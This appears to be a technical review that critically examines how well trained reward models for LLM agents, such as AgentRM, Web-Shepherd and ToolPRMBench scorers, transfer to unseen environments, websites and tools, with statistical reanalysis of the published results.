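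An analysis by Biré and colleagues shows why both limits are useful. On one flight-booking task, they checked whether the three actions Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed at each step included the one a successful GPT-4.1 agent had taken. That action was missing in about half of the steps, and Biré and colleagues conclude that poor proposals are the main obstacle. But when the action was included, the scorer chose it only 27 percent of the time, while a random pick from three would choose it about 33 percent of the time. This weakens the case for blaming the proposals alone, though it does not prove that the scorer was worse than chance, because this is a single task and other actions may have been just as good.

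To measure how much is lost in transfer, researchers also need a scorer trained on the target task. If a transferred scorer gains five points in a new environment, little is lost if the scorer trained there gains six, but much is lost if it gains 30. Xia and colleagues trained separate scorers on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but none on a held-out environment. Biré and colleagues made the comparison for flight booking, using one scorer trained on the target site and another trained on different travel sites.

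A fair comparison also fixes the budget, because the money spent on five attempts might buy a single attempt by a much better policy model. Biré and colleagues added up the price of all the tokens that the policy model reads and writes and those that the scorer's frozen model reads. They also gave the unaided agent two attempts at each task and counted the task as successful if either worked. With this oracle selection, the unaided agent did about as well as the agent with the scorer did in one attempt.

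### How large a gain has to be

If an agent's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n independent tasks is

√( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, the value used for the last column of the first table. For 25 mazes it is √(0.25 ÷ 25) = 0.10, or 10 points, and for 200 shopping tasks it is 3.5 points. A measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95 percent of the time, so a maze score of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 30 and 70 percent.

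For progress rates, the numbers in the table are upper bounds if the tasks are independent, because partial-credit scores vary no more than pass-or-fail scores with the same average. The tasks may not be independent, since the 60 PDDL puzzles come from only four games and an agent that misunderstands one game will probably fail most of its puzzles.

Comparing two methods on the same tasks can reduce the error, depending on how many individual results change. Suppose an agent solves 13 of 25 mazes alone and 18 with a scorer, a gain of 20 points. If five mazes went from failure to success and none got worse, the standard error of the gain is 8 points. If nine improved and four got worse, it is 14 points. Both cases have the same averages, which is a good reason to publish the result for every task.

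AgentRM's overall score has a different weakness. It weights each environment by its number of test tasks, and the three held-in environments have 424 of the 741 tasks, or 57 percent. A scorer that gained 10 points in each of those three and nothing elsewhere would raise the overall score by 5.7 points without any transfer. BabyAI accounts for another 15 percent, which leaves 28 percent for the five less familiar environments.

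An average over the held-out environments alone is more informative. Giving all six equal weight would prevent BabyAI from dominating the average and make it only slightly less precise. For scores of 50, the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to 3.3. But the 20 Jericho games would then count as much as the 112 BabyAI tasks, so the separate results still matter.

### Why good rankings can give bad searches

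Testing a scorer on stored attempts takes much less compute than running a search with it. A common measure for this test is AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

A scorer can do well on this measure and still be useless in a search. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at an easy task and one of five at a hard task. The scorer scores attempts only by the task's difficulty, giving 0.8 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.2 to every attempt at the hard one. Of the 25 possible pairs of a success and a failure, it orders 16 correctly, ties on eight and gets one wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.80. But best-of-5 chooses among attempts at the same task, which all have the same score, so the choice is no better than random.

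Comparing only attempts at the same task removes this problem, but a scorer can still have high pairwise accuracy and choose badly, because best-of-N uses only the top-ranked attempt. If one of five attempts succeeds and the scorer ranks it second, behind a convincing failure, it has ordered three of the four success-failure pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 75 percent, but best-of-N picks the failure. If this happened on every task, best-of-N would never succeed, while a random pick would succeed a fifth of the time.

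AgentRM's results on PDDL may be a case of this kind. Xia and colleagues took pairs of states whose progress rates differed by more than 30 points and tested how often a prompted language model and the trained scorer could tell which state was further along. The prompted model was right 70.7 percent of the time and the trained scorer 65.4 percent. But in best-of-5, the prompted model's picks had an average progress rate of 22.9, compared with 33.3 for the trained scorer's. The prompted model saw two states at a time in the first test and compared five whole attempts in the second, which may explain part of the reversal. With 60 puzzles, chance may also explain some of it.

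In a beam search, the scorer also influences which states the agent reaches. If it scores a certain kind of page too highly, the search will keep returning to such pages, which may be rare in the stored data.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether accuracy on stored examples predicts success in a search. The benchmark has almost 1,000 decision points from four existing tests of tool-using agents. Each decision point includes the history so far, the tool descriptions, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. In one, a user wants to copy files into a backup folder. The wrong action gives the copy tool full file paths, which the tool does not accept, while the correct action first changes to the right directory.

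Some of the wrong actions came from letting a model replace one step in a known solution. Others came from complete attempts that failed, in which a language model located the first mistake and proposed a correction. Three language models then checked the labels, and the result agreed with human judgement in 96 percent of a random sample of 100.

As a check, Li and colleagues used various models as scorers in best-of-8 searches on two of the four tests, GTA and BFCL. A model's accuracy on the stored pairs correlated strongly with how much it improved the search. Models with accuracy below 50 percent often made the agent's results worse.

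Stored pairs can therefore identify a scorer that is likely to do harm, at least for these tools. They are less reliable for choosing between two good scorers. Accuracy on the GTA pairs ranges from 30 to 92 percent across the models in the benchmark. Over so wide a range, the correlation can be strong even if a small difference in accuracy, such as 80 versus 75 percent, is a poor guide to which scorer will work better. GTA also has only 118 pairs, so each of those two figures has a standard error of about four points.

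## What happened when AgentRM was tried in environments it had never seen?

Xia and colleagues began with a small experiment on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. They fine-tuned the policy model on one of the three and tested on all of them, then separately did the same with a reward model. In both versions, the system made five attempts at each task and a reward model picked one. Each cell below gives the change in points from fine-tuning the policy model, then the change from fine-tuning the reward model.

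| Trained on | Tested on WebShop | Tested on ALFWorld | Tested on SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +3.6 / +9.0 | −34.3 / +5.7 | −44.4 / +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | −8.4 / −2.1 | +36.5 / +7.0 | −33.2 / −0.1 |
| SciWorld | −42.7 / 0.0 | −35.1 / +4.8 | +20.9 / +14.4 |

The fine-tuned policy models gained an average of 20.3 points in the environments they were trained on and lost 33.0 in the others. The reward models gained 10.2 points in the environments they were trained on and 4.1 in the others. Two of the six results in the other environments were slightly negative, both from the reward model trained on ALFWorld. Xia and colleagues suggest that this model learned less because its training data recorded only success or failure, whereas the other two environments award partial credit.

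The results behind the average of 4.1 varied by environment. On SciWorld, the scorer trained on shopping did slightly better than the one trained on SciWorld. On ALFWorld, both scorers trained elsewhere came within about two points of the one trained there. On WebShop, the scorer trained there produced a nine-point gain, while those trained elsewhere produced none. A scorer can apparently learn something from shopping that also helps with laboratory tasks, but judging purchases seems to require training on WebShop.

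The SciWorld gains are far larger than the 1.6 points that the full AgentRM later gained there over a single attempt, but the baselines probably differ. Xia and colleagues describe the SciWorld gains as improvements after fine-tuning, so the comparison was probably with picks by an untrained scorer, which does badly on SciWorld. If so, the gains come from better selection and not from the extra attempts, but the baseline was weak.

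### The main results

For the nine-environment comparison, Xia and colleagues trained one scorer on all three environments and used it to guide LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which they had not fine-tuned. The explicit scorer learned from search-tree values, and the implicit one learned from the results of finished attempts. The baseline, greedy search, makes a single attempt.

| Environment | Greedy search | Implicit, best-of-5 | Explicit, best-of-5 | Explicit, beam search |
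|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (held-in) | 57.8 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| ALFWorld (held-in) | 51.1 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| SciWorld (held-in) | 48.5 | 35.4 | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 58.2 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Jericho | 22.5 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 26.0 | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | 76.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| ToolOperation | 41.6 | 38.8 | 43.9 | 40.6 |
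| Overall | 52.7 | 54.7 | 61.5 | 63.3 |

The main result is that the explicit scorer added 8.8 points with best-of-5. Xia and colleagues don't divide this gain between familiar and unfamiliar environments, but the split can be calculated by weighting each environment's gain by its number of test tasks. They list 40 tasks for ToolOperation, which would make the overall gain 8.6. The following calculation uses 20 instead, because only that number reproduces their published averages exactly.

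| Test tasks | Implicit, best-of-5 | Explicit, best-of-5 | Explicit, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in environments | +1.9 | +7.8 | +10.5 |
| Held-out environments | +2.2 | +10.3 | +10.7 |
| Held-out without BabyAI | −0.2 | +5.4 | +5.5 |
| All nine environments | +2.0 | +8.8 | +10.6 |

With 40 tasks for ToolOperation, the explicit scorer raised held-out scores by 9.8 points under best-of-5, or by 5.1 without BabyAI. Either way, AgentRM raised scores at least as much in environments it had never seen as in the three it was trained on (WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld), so its benefit is not limited to those three.

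BabyAI accounts for much of the held-out gain, though. Its 18.5-point gain is nearly three times the standard error, even if the errors of the two scores are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But BabyAI is the held-out environment most like the training data.

Most of the remaining gain comes from the mazes, where the agent solved 20 of 25 instead of 13. Without BabyAI and the mazes, the gain is only about 1.8 points across the other four held-out environments (the text adventures, the planning puzzles and the two sets of tools). These four have 160 tasks in total, and a single score of 50 on that many tasks has a standard error of about four points. AgentRM may well help a little in these environments, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

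Beam search raised the overall gain from 8.8 to 10.6 points, but nearly all of the increase came from the three training environments. In the held-out environments, beam search scored higher than best-of-5 on PDDL, slightly higher on BabyAI, and lower on the other four. Perhaps step scores transfer less well than final scores, but the evidence is weak, since the drop in the maze environment amounts to only two mazes.

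PDDL is the only environment where best-of-5 with the explicit scorer did worse than greedy search. The score fell from 37.7 to 33.3, while beam search raised it to 41.4. With 60 puzzles, each of these scores has a standard error of about six points, so chance could easily produce either change.

The drop on PDDL may come from the sampled attempts rather than the scorer. Xia and colleagues report seven best-of-5 results on PDDL with this policy model, including those for the other scorers and several variants of the explicit one, and all seven are below greedy search. If the variants chose among the same sampled attempts, the seven results are not independent, but they would then suggest that the attempts were the problem. Random sampling probably hurts in a planning puzzle, where one bad move can block the solution, so even a scorer that chooses well may do worse than a single greedy attempt.

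AgentRM's rank among other agents is less clear than its gain over greedy search. Xia and colleagues say that it beats the best general agent by 4.0 points, scoring 63.3 with beam search against AgentGym's 59.3. But their table also includes a higher overall score of 64.9 for ATLAS, an agent fine-tuned on seven of the nine environments. On the two environments ATLAS had not seen, Jericho and PDDL, it scored 18.2 and 15.8, well below AgentRM and below the untrained LLaMA model.

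### How much of the gain comes from the scorer?

Xia and colleagues do not report the average of the five attempts, so it is uncertain how much of the gain over greedy search came from the scorer. The other scorers give a rough idea, because they also chose from five attempts sampled from the same policy model.

Greedy search solved 52 percent of the mazes, compared with 68 percent for the implicit scorer and 72 percent for a prompted language model that had not been trained to score attempts. Either both scorers were good at mazes, or the sampled attempts were already better than the greedy one. An agent that always takes its most likely action can easily walk in circles, and some randomness helps it escape. Much of AgentRM's 28-point gain in the mazes may therefore have little to do with the quality of its scores. The same may be true of ToolQuery, where all three scorers gained between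 five and seven points.

SciWorld shows the opposite pattern. The explicit scorer reached 50.1, greedy search 48.5, the implicit scorer 35.4 and the prompted model 29.3. The sampled attempts were probably much worse than the greedy one, so the explicit scorer had to choose well to beat greedy search even slightly. It may therefore have contributed much more than its 1.6-point gain.

Comparing the explicit and implicit scorers avoids some of this problem, since both choose from five attempts. The explicit scorer did better in all nine environments, and its lead in the held-out environments, excluding BabyAI, was 5.6 points. If the implicit scorer is at least as good as a random pick, this is decent evidence that the explicit scorer can pick better attempts in unfamiliar environments. But a scorer can be worse than random, and only the missing average could rule that out.

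The gains also depend on which version of LLaMA-3-8B attempts the tasks. The search trees that supplied AgentRM's training data came from a copy fine-tuned on expert attempts. When Xia and colleagues used the scorer with this copy, best-of-5 raised its WebShop score from 61.4 to 71.0. With the original model, the same scorer raised it from 57.8 to only 62.4. The fine-tuned copy also improved from 71.6 to 94.8 on ALFWorld and from 66.6 to 76.1 on SciWorld, using the versions of those environments that the training data came from. Beam search brought its WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld scores to 75.3, 96.3 and 82.6, the best results in the paper. These results show how much better the scorer can do when both the environments and the policy model are familiar from training.

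### Rewording, more data and other checks

The rewording test checked whether agents had memorised the action names in ALFWorld. AgentGym's success rate fell from 61.9 percent on the original version to an average of 37.5 percent on the four reworded versions. The rate for Agent-FLAN, another fine-tuned agent, fell from 67.2 to 38.2 percent, while AgentRM's fell only from 54.5 to 51.3 percent. The rate for AgentRefine, which learned from tasks written by a language model, rose from 44.8 to 50.4 percent.

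AgentRM's stability may not be due to the scorer. The policy model in this test had never been fine-tuned on ALFWorld, so it had no memorised actions that rewording the tasks could disrupt. The comparison also omits the policy model working alone on the reworded tasks, so it is unclear whether the scorer's contribution grew, shrank or stayed the same.

In the harder version of the test, Xia and colleagues removed all ALFWorld data and retrained AgentRM. Oddly, its success rate of 54.5 percent and progress rate of 67.7 were identical to the originals. Identical numbers make sense for AgentRefine, which never trained on ALFWorld, so nothing changed. But a retrained scorer should pick a different attempt on at least a few of the 134 tasks. Those changes could cancel out in the success rate, but they are less likely to cancel out in the progress rate as well. Xia and colleagues offer no explanation.

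If the numbers are correct, AgentRM gained 16.6 points over greedy search in a household it had never seen, which would be among the paper's strongest transfer results. The first experiment makes a large gain plausible but can't confirm the exact figures. In that experiment, scorers trained only on WebShop or only on SciWorld did nearly as well on ALFWorld as the local scorer.

More training data helped, but a small amount gave over half of the benefit. With about 4,000 states, AgentRM's overall score was 57.6, 4.9 points above greedy search. The full set of 353,000 states added another 3.9 points, or about 0.6 per doubling. Xia and colleagues see no sign of saturation and expect more environments to improve the scorer further. Their results don't test that expectation, because all the added states came from the same three environments, which also make up more than half of the overall score.

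The reward models also did better than policy models trained on the same number of examples, both at about 4,000 and at about 48,000. The policy models were not short of text to learn from, because each of their examples was a whole attempt, while each of the reward models' examples was a single state.

Xia and colleagues also compared the general scorer with three scorers that were each trained on a single environment. The general scorer did better in most of the nine environments, and they conclude that varied training tasks improve transfer. This is plausible, but the general scorer was also trained on the combined data of the other three. A fair test of variety would hold the number of training states constant.

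Removing only the agent's reasoning or only the observations from the scorer's input lowered results by less than half a point overall. Giving the scorer only the actions lowered them by 3.2 points overall. Weighted by test tasks, that loss was 1.5 points in the held-in environments and 5.8 in the held-out ones. In the held-out environments other than BabyAI, results with the actions-only scorer were about three points below greedy search.

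Half of the loss on held-out environments comes from the mazes, but it makes sense that performance fell rather than rose. In a familiar shop, a list of clicks can be enough to tell whether the agent is on course, because the scorer has learned what usually follows them. In an unfamiliar maze, "move left" means little unless the scorer also has the agent's location. Xia and colleagues conclude that developers could save computation by using actions alone, but this advice seems safe only for environments used in training.

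Finally, Xia and colleagues tried AgentRM outside agent tasks. Best-of-5 changed the scores from 81.1 to 79.1 on GSM8K (school mathematics), from 48.4 to 49.2 on MATH500 (competition mathematics) and from 13.3 to 13.9 on CodeContests (programming). They interpret these flat results as a sign that the scorer has acquired general reasoning abilities and does not merely fit patterns from agent tasks. This is hard to accept, because a scorer that could recognise correct solutions should have improved the results when given five to choose from, and picking at random could easily have produced the same scores. The results show at most that using AgentRM outside agent tasks does little harm.

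### Do values overfit less than actions?

Xia and colleagues attribute the contrast in their first experiment to what each model learns. Fine-tuning a policy model raises the probability of the action sequences in its training data, which can suppress other sequences that would be right in other environments. A reward model learns to predict a score for how well an attempt is going, so it is less sensitive to the exact wording of an action.

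A simpler explanation is that the reward model only filters what the policy model proposes. If the reward model's scores are meaningless in a new environment, the result is still roughly an average attempt by a working policy model. Fine-tuning the policy model, by contrast, can make the proposals themselves useless. Xia and colleagues observe that a policy model trained on SciWorld but not on BabyAI tends to stick to SciWorld's actions, and laboratory commands achieve nothing in a grid world. This could explain the loss of 33 points even if values were just as hard to transfer as actions.

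The implicit scorer helps separate the two explanations. It computes its scores from the probabilities that a trained language model assigns to words, so it should share some of the policy model's weaknesses, but it acts as a filter. In the held-out environments without BabyAI, it performed about as well as greedy search. This suggests that filtering alone prevents the collapse, and that how the scorer learns accounts for a smaller difference, perhaps the 5.6 points between the implicit and explicit scorers. The comparison is loose because the implicit model trained on progress rates, while the fine-tuned policy models trained on expert attempts.

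Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied that smaller difference with better controls in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss, so only the way of computing the score differed.

The researchers analyzed how a training step on one text changes the scores of others. An explicit model computes a text's score from its internal representation of that text, so raising one answer's score tends to raise the scores of answers with similar representations, which often have similar content. In an implicit model, the effect depends more on the particular words, so raising one answer's score can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Consistent with this, the explicit models were usually more accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test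 answers.

This supports the idea that learning through word probabilities makes a scorer sensitive to wording, but it doesn't explain AgentRM's results in mazes or with tools. When Razin and colleagues moved from general chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. A new agent environment changes both the words and the subject, so we can't clearly predict the results there from their findings. AgentRM's two scorers also differ in their training data, which may matter more than how they compute the score.

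Razin and colleagues also found that an implicit model, which judges answers through word probabilities, can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. This counts against the common belief that implicit models do worse because they have to learn both. The test was a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0 percent, but it could not generate a single correct route.

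### How well do trained policy models generalise?

The contrast that motivated AgentRM also depends on how the policy model was trained. Xia and colleagues left training theirs with reinforcement learning for future work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions in its more successful attempts more likely. Two studies from 2026 provide part of the missing comparison, but their results conflict on whether training in one environment helps or hurts performance in others.

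In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on one of five environments at a time and tested them on the other four. The models gained an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points in the unseen environments, compared with roughly 40 to 50 points in the ones they had trained on. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 tests in unseen environments.

Some of the gains came from skills that carried over between environments. After training on SearchQA, in which an agent answers questions with a search engine, the 7B model's score on WebShop rose from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. The worst result was also on WebShop, where training on BabyAI reduced the 7B model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at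 every step, and Xi, Guo and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training an agent in one environment mostly lowered its success rate in others. They started with either a Llama-3.1-8B model given 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop or one trained to imitate examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. They then did the main training on WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Success rates in the environments not used for the main training fell by an average of 9.5 points for the first model and 4.4 for the second.

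All three studies trained on WebShop and tested on ALFWorld, and vice versa. The table shows the changes in points. The studies use different metrics and versions of the environments, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Study | Policy model and training | WebShop to ALFWorld | ALFWorld to WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuning without reinforcement learning | −34.3 | −8.4 |
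| Xi, Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | +9.9 | +6.6 |
| Xi, Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | −2.4 | +5.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning after a short start on WebShop | −15.0 | −19.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning after imitation | −4.9 | −7.8 |

The loss of 19.2 points is a special case. Llama-3.1-8B could barely complete a WebShop task before its 20 steps of training there, so the later training on ALFWorld mostly erased a skill that the model had just acquired. That is forgetting, not a failure to transfer. (Liu and colleagues also give two different figures for this model's final WebShop score, 15.2 in their main table and 10.8 in another. Both are well below the starting score of 34.4.)

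Their second starting point was a model already trained to imitate examples, which reduced later forgetting in the environments those examples covered. After training on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell by 11 percent of its starting value, compared with 56 percent without imitation. The examples did not cover Sokoban, and training on WebShop lowered the Sokoban score by 36 percent, whereas without imitation it rose by 2 percent. This agrees with Xia and colleagues that imitation can make a policy model worse in unfamiliar environments. It also suggests that the size of the loss depends on how the model is trained.

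Even the unfavourable results from reinforcement learning are much better than an average loss of 33 points. The favourable ones are close to the 4.1-point gain from reward models in unseen environments in Xia and colleagues' first experiment. A trained policy model also needs only one attempt, while AgentRM needs five and a scorer. The studies used different language models and mostly different environments, so their results don't show which approach transfers better. But they make the choice between training the policy model and training a scorer look less one-sided than it did in 2025.

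Training on several environments narrows the gap further. Xi, Guo and colleagues trained the 7B model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, the item-crafting game. It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only on TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. The order of training also affected scores in environments the model had never seen. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score more than 15 points higher than the reverse order.

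Liu and colleagues also found a way to reduce the losses without adding an environment. In half of the training attempts, they inserted irrelevant text into the observations, such as a shopping page on a monitor in one of ALFWorld's rooms, so the model had to learn to pick out what mattered. With this change, the model that had started from imitation and trained on WebShop scored 25.8 percent on ALFWorld, up from 17.0 percent without it. That was also higher than the 21.9 percent it had scored before the training. On Sokoban and SciWorld, it recovered only part of what it had lost.

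## What have later studies found on unseen websites, tools and code?

Much of AgentRM's gain outside its training environments came from BabyAI, which resembles the household and laboratory tasks in its training data. If that resemblance explains the gain, a scorer should work well on a new website of a familiar kind, less well with new tools and badly in a different field of work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover all three cases, though each uses a different kind of scorer.

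### A new site for a familiar errand

The smallest of these changes is from one travel site to another. Biré and colleagues, whose small network picks among three proposed actions on a live website, trained one version on data from Google Flights and another on data from three other sites. They tested both on Google Flights, which has 39 tasks in their benchmark. Of the other sites, Skyscanner and Momondo also book flights but have different pages and features, while Cruisecritic books cruises. A language model wrote 40 tasks for each of these three sites, starting from a few Google Flights tasks. The policy model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

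| Scorer's training data | Success on Google Flights (%) |
|---|---|
| No scorer, one proposal per step | 26.2 ± 6.4 |
| Skyscanner, Momondo and Cruisecritic | 42.7 ± 5.8 |
| Google Flights | 48.3 ± 6.2 |

The scorer trained elsewhere gained 16.5 points, three quarters of the local scorer's 22.1. The 5.6-point difference is smaller than either scorer's margin of error, so the true loss from transfer could be zero or considerably larger. If the published margins are standard errors, the 16.5-point gain is only about twice its standard error.

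In the main experiment, picking at random from three proposals by the same policy model succeeded in 24.4 percent of attempts on Google Flights, so the extra proposals alone do not explain the gain. The scorer in that experiment, trained on data from all 15 benchmark sites, including Google Flights, also reached 42.7 percent. The exact match is probably luck, but it suggests that data from three similar sites can be about as useful as data from a broad mix that includes the target site.

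However, Biré and colleagues found that the scorer trained on other sites needed more recorded attempts to reach a comparable level of success. They suspect that the tasks on those sites were harder, so fewer attempts succeeded. The gap shrinks when they count only successful attempts. Their explanation is plausible because the network's only reward signal is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt.

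They conclude that the agent can transfer general knowledge of booking, browsing and comparing flights. The scorer may instead have learned something more general, such as how to close a pop-up or confirm a date. Training a third scorer on the recipe and news sites in the same benchmark would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they did not do this. The instructions were also probably close to those in the test, since the language model had worked from Google Flights tasks. The experiment therefore supports transfer to new pages when the task is almost unchanged.

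### Checklists for websites in general

A scorer for all kinds of websites needs a description of progress that does not depend on one site's layout. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist for this. The scorer, also called Web-Shepherd, first breaks an instruction into subgoals, usually three to five. For every proposed action, it then writes a short comment and judges the progress on each subgoal.

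The judgement for each item is "Yes", "In Progress" or "No", and the score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the first two:

item score = P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)

The action's score is the average of its item scores. Suppose the checklist for the sandals task has three items: find anti-slip sandals, choose black and buy them. For a click on the 17-dollar pair, the model might give the first item a "Yes" probability of 0.8 and an "In Progress" probability of 0.2, for a score of 0.9. If the second item has an "In Progress" probability of 0.6 and no chance of "Yes", it scores 0.3. If the third scores 0, the click scores 0.4.

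The training data consist of about 40,000 pairs of actions. Human annotators wrote instructions and demonstrated how to carry them out on real websites. For each step, several policy models proposed alternatives. Kim and colleagues filtered out some that were also valid, then kept the remaining ones that differed from the annotator's action as wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in broad terms so that the scorer depends less on the details of one site. For example, setting filter A and setting filter B become a single subgoal called "filtering".

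In the first test, the scorer ranks five actions at each step of a task. A task counts as correct only if the scorer ranks the right action first at every step. The table gives the percentage of correct tasks for versions that read only text. The GPT-4o column gives a rough idea of how difficult each set is. GPT-4o is a general model that received a checklist but no training as a scorer.

| Test set | GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd 3B | Web-Shepherd 8B |
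|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 7.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 5.1 | 43.6 | 51.3 |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 11.6 | 47.1 | 61.2 |
| WebArena | 15.0 | 60.0 | 85.0 |

The larger model did about as well on "new domains" as on "new tasks", but this may not show that it transfers without loss. These names come from Mind2Web, an older collection of web tasks, and describe how much each set differs from Mind2Web's own training data. Kim and colleagues chose their training sites from those in Mind2Web, so some of the "new" websites may have been in Web-Shepherd's training data.

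WebArena, a set of simulated sites, is a better test of transfer, and Kim and colleagues treat it as outside the training distribution. The larger model's 85 percent is uncertain, though, because the sample appears to be small. All the WebArena percentages are multiples of five, which suggests 20 tasks, so the model probably got 17 right, with a standard error of about eight points. The benchmark also supplies a reference checklist for each task, which removes one of the harder parts of judging an unfamiliar site. When Web-Shepherd writes its own checklist, it sometimes assumes features that the site lacks, such as a filter. Kim and colleagues list this among its three most frequent sources of error.

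On 165 WebArena tasks, the policy model proposed five actions at each step, and the agent took the one the reward model scored highest. The larger Web-Shepherd model raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23.6 to 34.5 percent and GPT-4o's from 31.5 to 39.4 percent. If the errors are independent, the first gain is a little over twice its standard error and the second is about one and a half times its standard error.

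The experiment has no random-choice baseline, but it does compare Web-Shepherd with another scorer. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a checklist, chose among five proposals from the same policy model and reached 24.2 percent. Most of the 10.9-point gain with GPT-4o-mini as the policy model therefore seems to come from Web-Shepherd's choices rather than the extra proposals. The improvement was uneven across sites. With GPT-4o as the policy model, success rose from 19.4 to 35.5 percent on the map site but fell from 56.3 to 46.9 percent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects.

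Kim and colleagues also trained a 3B version that produced only a number, using the same data and the pairwise loss used by both Zhai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. It was less accurate, particularly on WebArena. They found that it made poor use of the checklist and was less sensitive to progress. Because the training data was the same, this comparison is good evidence that the form of a scorer's output affects how well it transfers.

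### New tools

Web-Shepherd did poorly when Li and colleagues tested it on tools instead of websites. In *ToolPRMBench*, where guessing between two actions gives 50 percent, the 8B version averaged 49.2 percent over the four sources. Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, averaged 53.7 percent. Training on websites apparently made it slightly worse at judging tool use, mostly on GTA, where its accuracy was 52.0 percent compared with 66.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. The comparison may understate Web-Shepherd's ability, since it normally judges a web page against a checklist.

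Three scorers trained for mathematics did little better, averaging between 50.8 and 52.8 percent, but their accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. One of them chose correctly in 69.4 percent of the ToolTalk pairs but only 29.7 percent of the 118 GTA pairs. A result that far below 50 percent is very unlikely to be chance. The scorer must have consistently preferred some feature of the wrong actions, so a search that relied on it on GTA tasks would probably do worse than picking at random.

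Li and colleagues then trained scorers of their own, starting from Qwen3-4B. The training data were 542 pairs from two of the sources, BFCL and ToolSandbox. GTA and ToolTalk, which use other tools, contributed nothing to training. The training took three forms:

- **Direct answers.** The model learned to name the correct action straight away.
- **Imitated reasoning.** It learned to write a short explanation before its answer, copying explanations by GPT-5-mini.
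- **Reinforcement learning.** It wrote eight answers to each question, and training reinforced those that chose the correct action.

The table shows each scorer's average accuracy on the two familiar sources and on the two unseen ones. The test pairs for the familiar sources come from instructions that were not in the training set. The models in the last three rows were not trained as scorers.

| Scorer | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk (unseen) |
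|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct answers | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated reasoning | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.7 | 77.4 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 39.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5 | 63.9 | 84.9 |

All three methods helped a great deal on familiar tools. On unseen tools, the two supervised methods left the model worse than before training, by 13 points with direct answers and 9 with imitated reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved it by 14. Li and colleagues report these as relative changes of −20.4, −13.6 and +21.8 percent, figures that match a comparison with the untrained model rather than with results on familiar tools. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in policy models, where imitation sometimes worsened later results in environments it had not covered.

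The version trained to imitate reasoning and the version trained with reinforcement learning both reason before they answer, so writing out reasoning was evidently not enough to protect the model. Perhaps a model that copies explanations learns a style of argument that suits the training tools, whereas a model rewarded for correct choices can keep whichever reasoning already works for it.

Several details make this result less conclusive. The unseen sources have only 204 pairs between them, and most of the change occurred on GTA. Direct answers lowered accuracy from 63.5 to 38.1 percent on GTA but left it near 65 percent on ToolTalk. Reinforcement learning added 21 points on GTA and 7 on ToolTalk. The reinforcement learning version also started from a model that had already gone through supervised training, so it received more training as well as a different kind.

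The unseen pairs may differ in more than their tools. The wrong actions in BFCL and ToolSandbox came from complete failed attempts, while those in GTA and ToolTalk seem to come from replacing a single step in a correct solution. A scorer may have learned what typical failed attempts look like, which would help less with spotting an isolated mistake.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models judge tool use better but that size cannot replace specialised training. Their overall averages support this. Qwen3's accuracy rises from 43.9 percent with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.0 percent with 14 billion, well below the 78.6 percent of the 4B scorer trained with reinforcement learning. But half of that average comes from the sources in the scorer's training data. On unseen tools, the 14B model without specialised training came within two points of the scorer, and GPT-5 beat the scorer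 by six points. Increasing Qwen3's size from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy on those tools by 12.5 points, nearly as much as reinforcement learning did.

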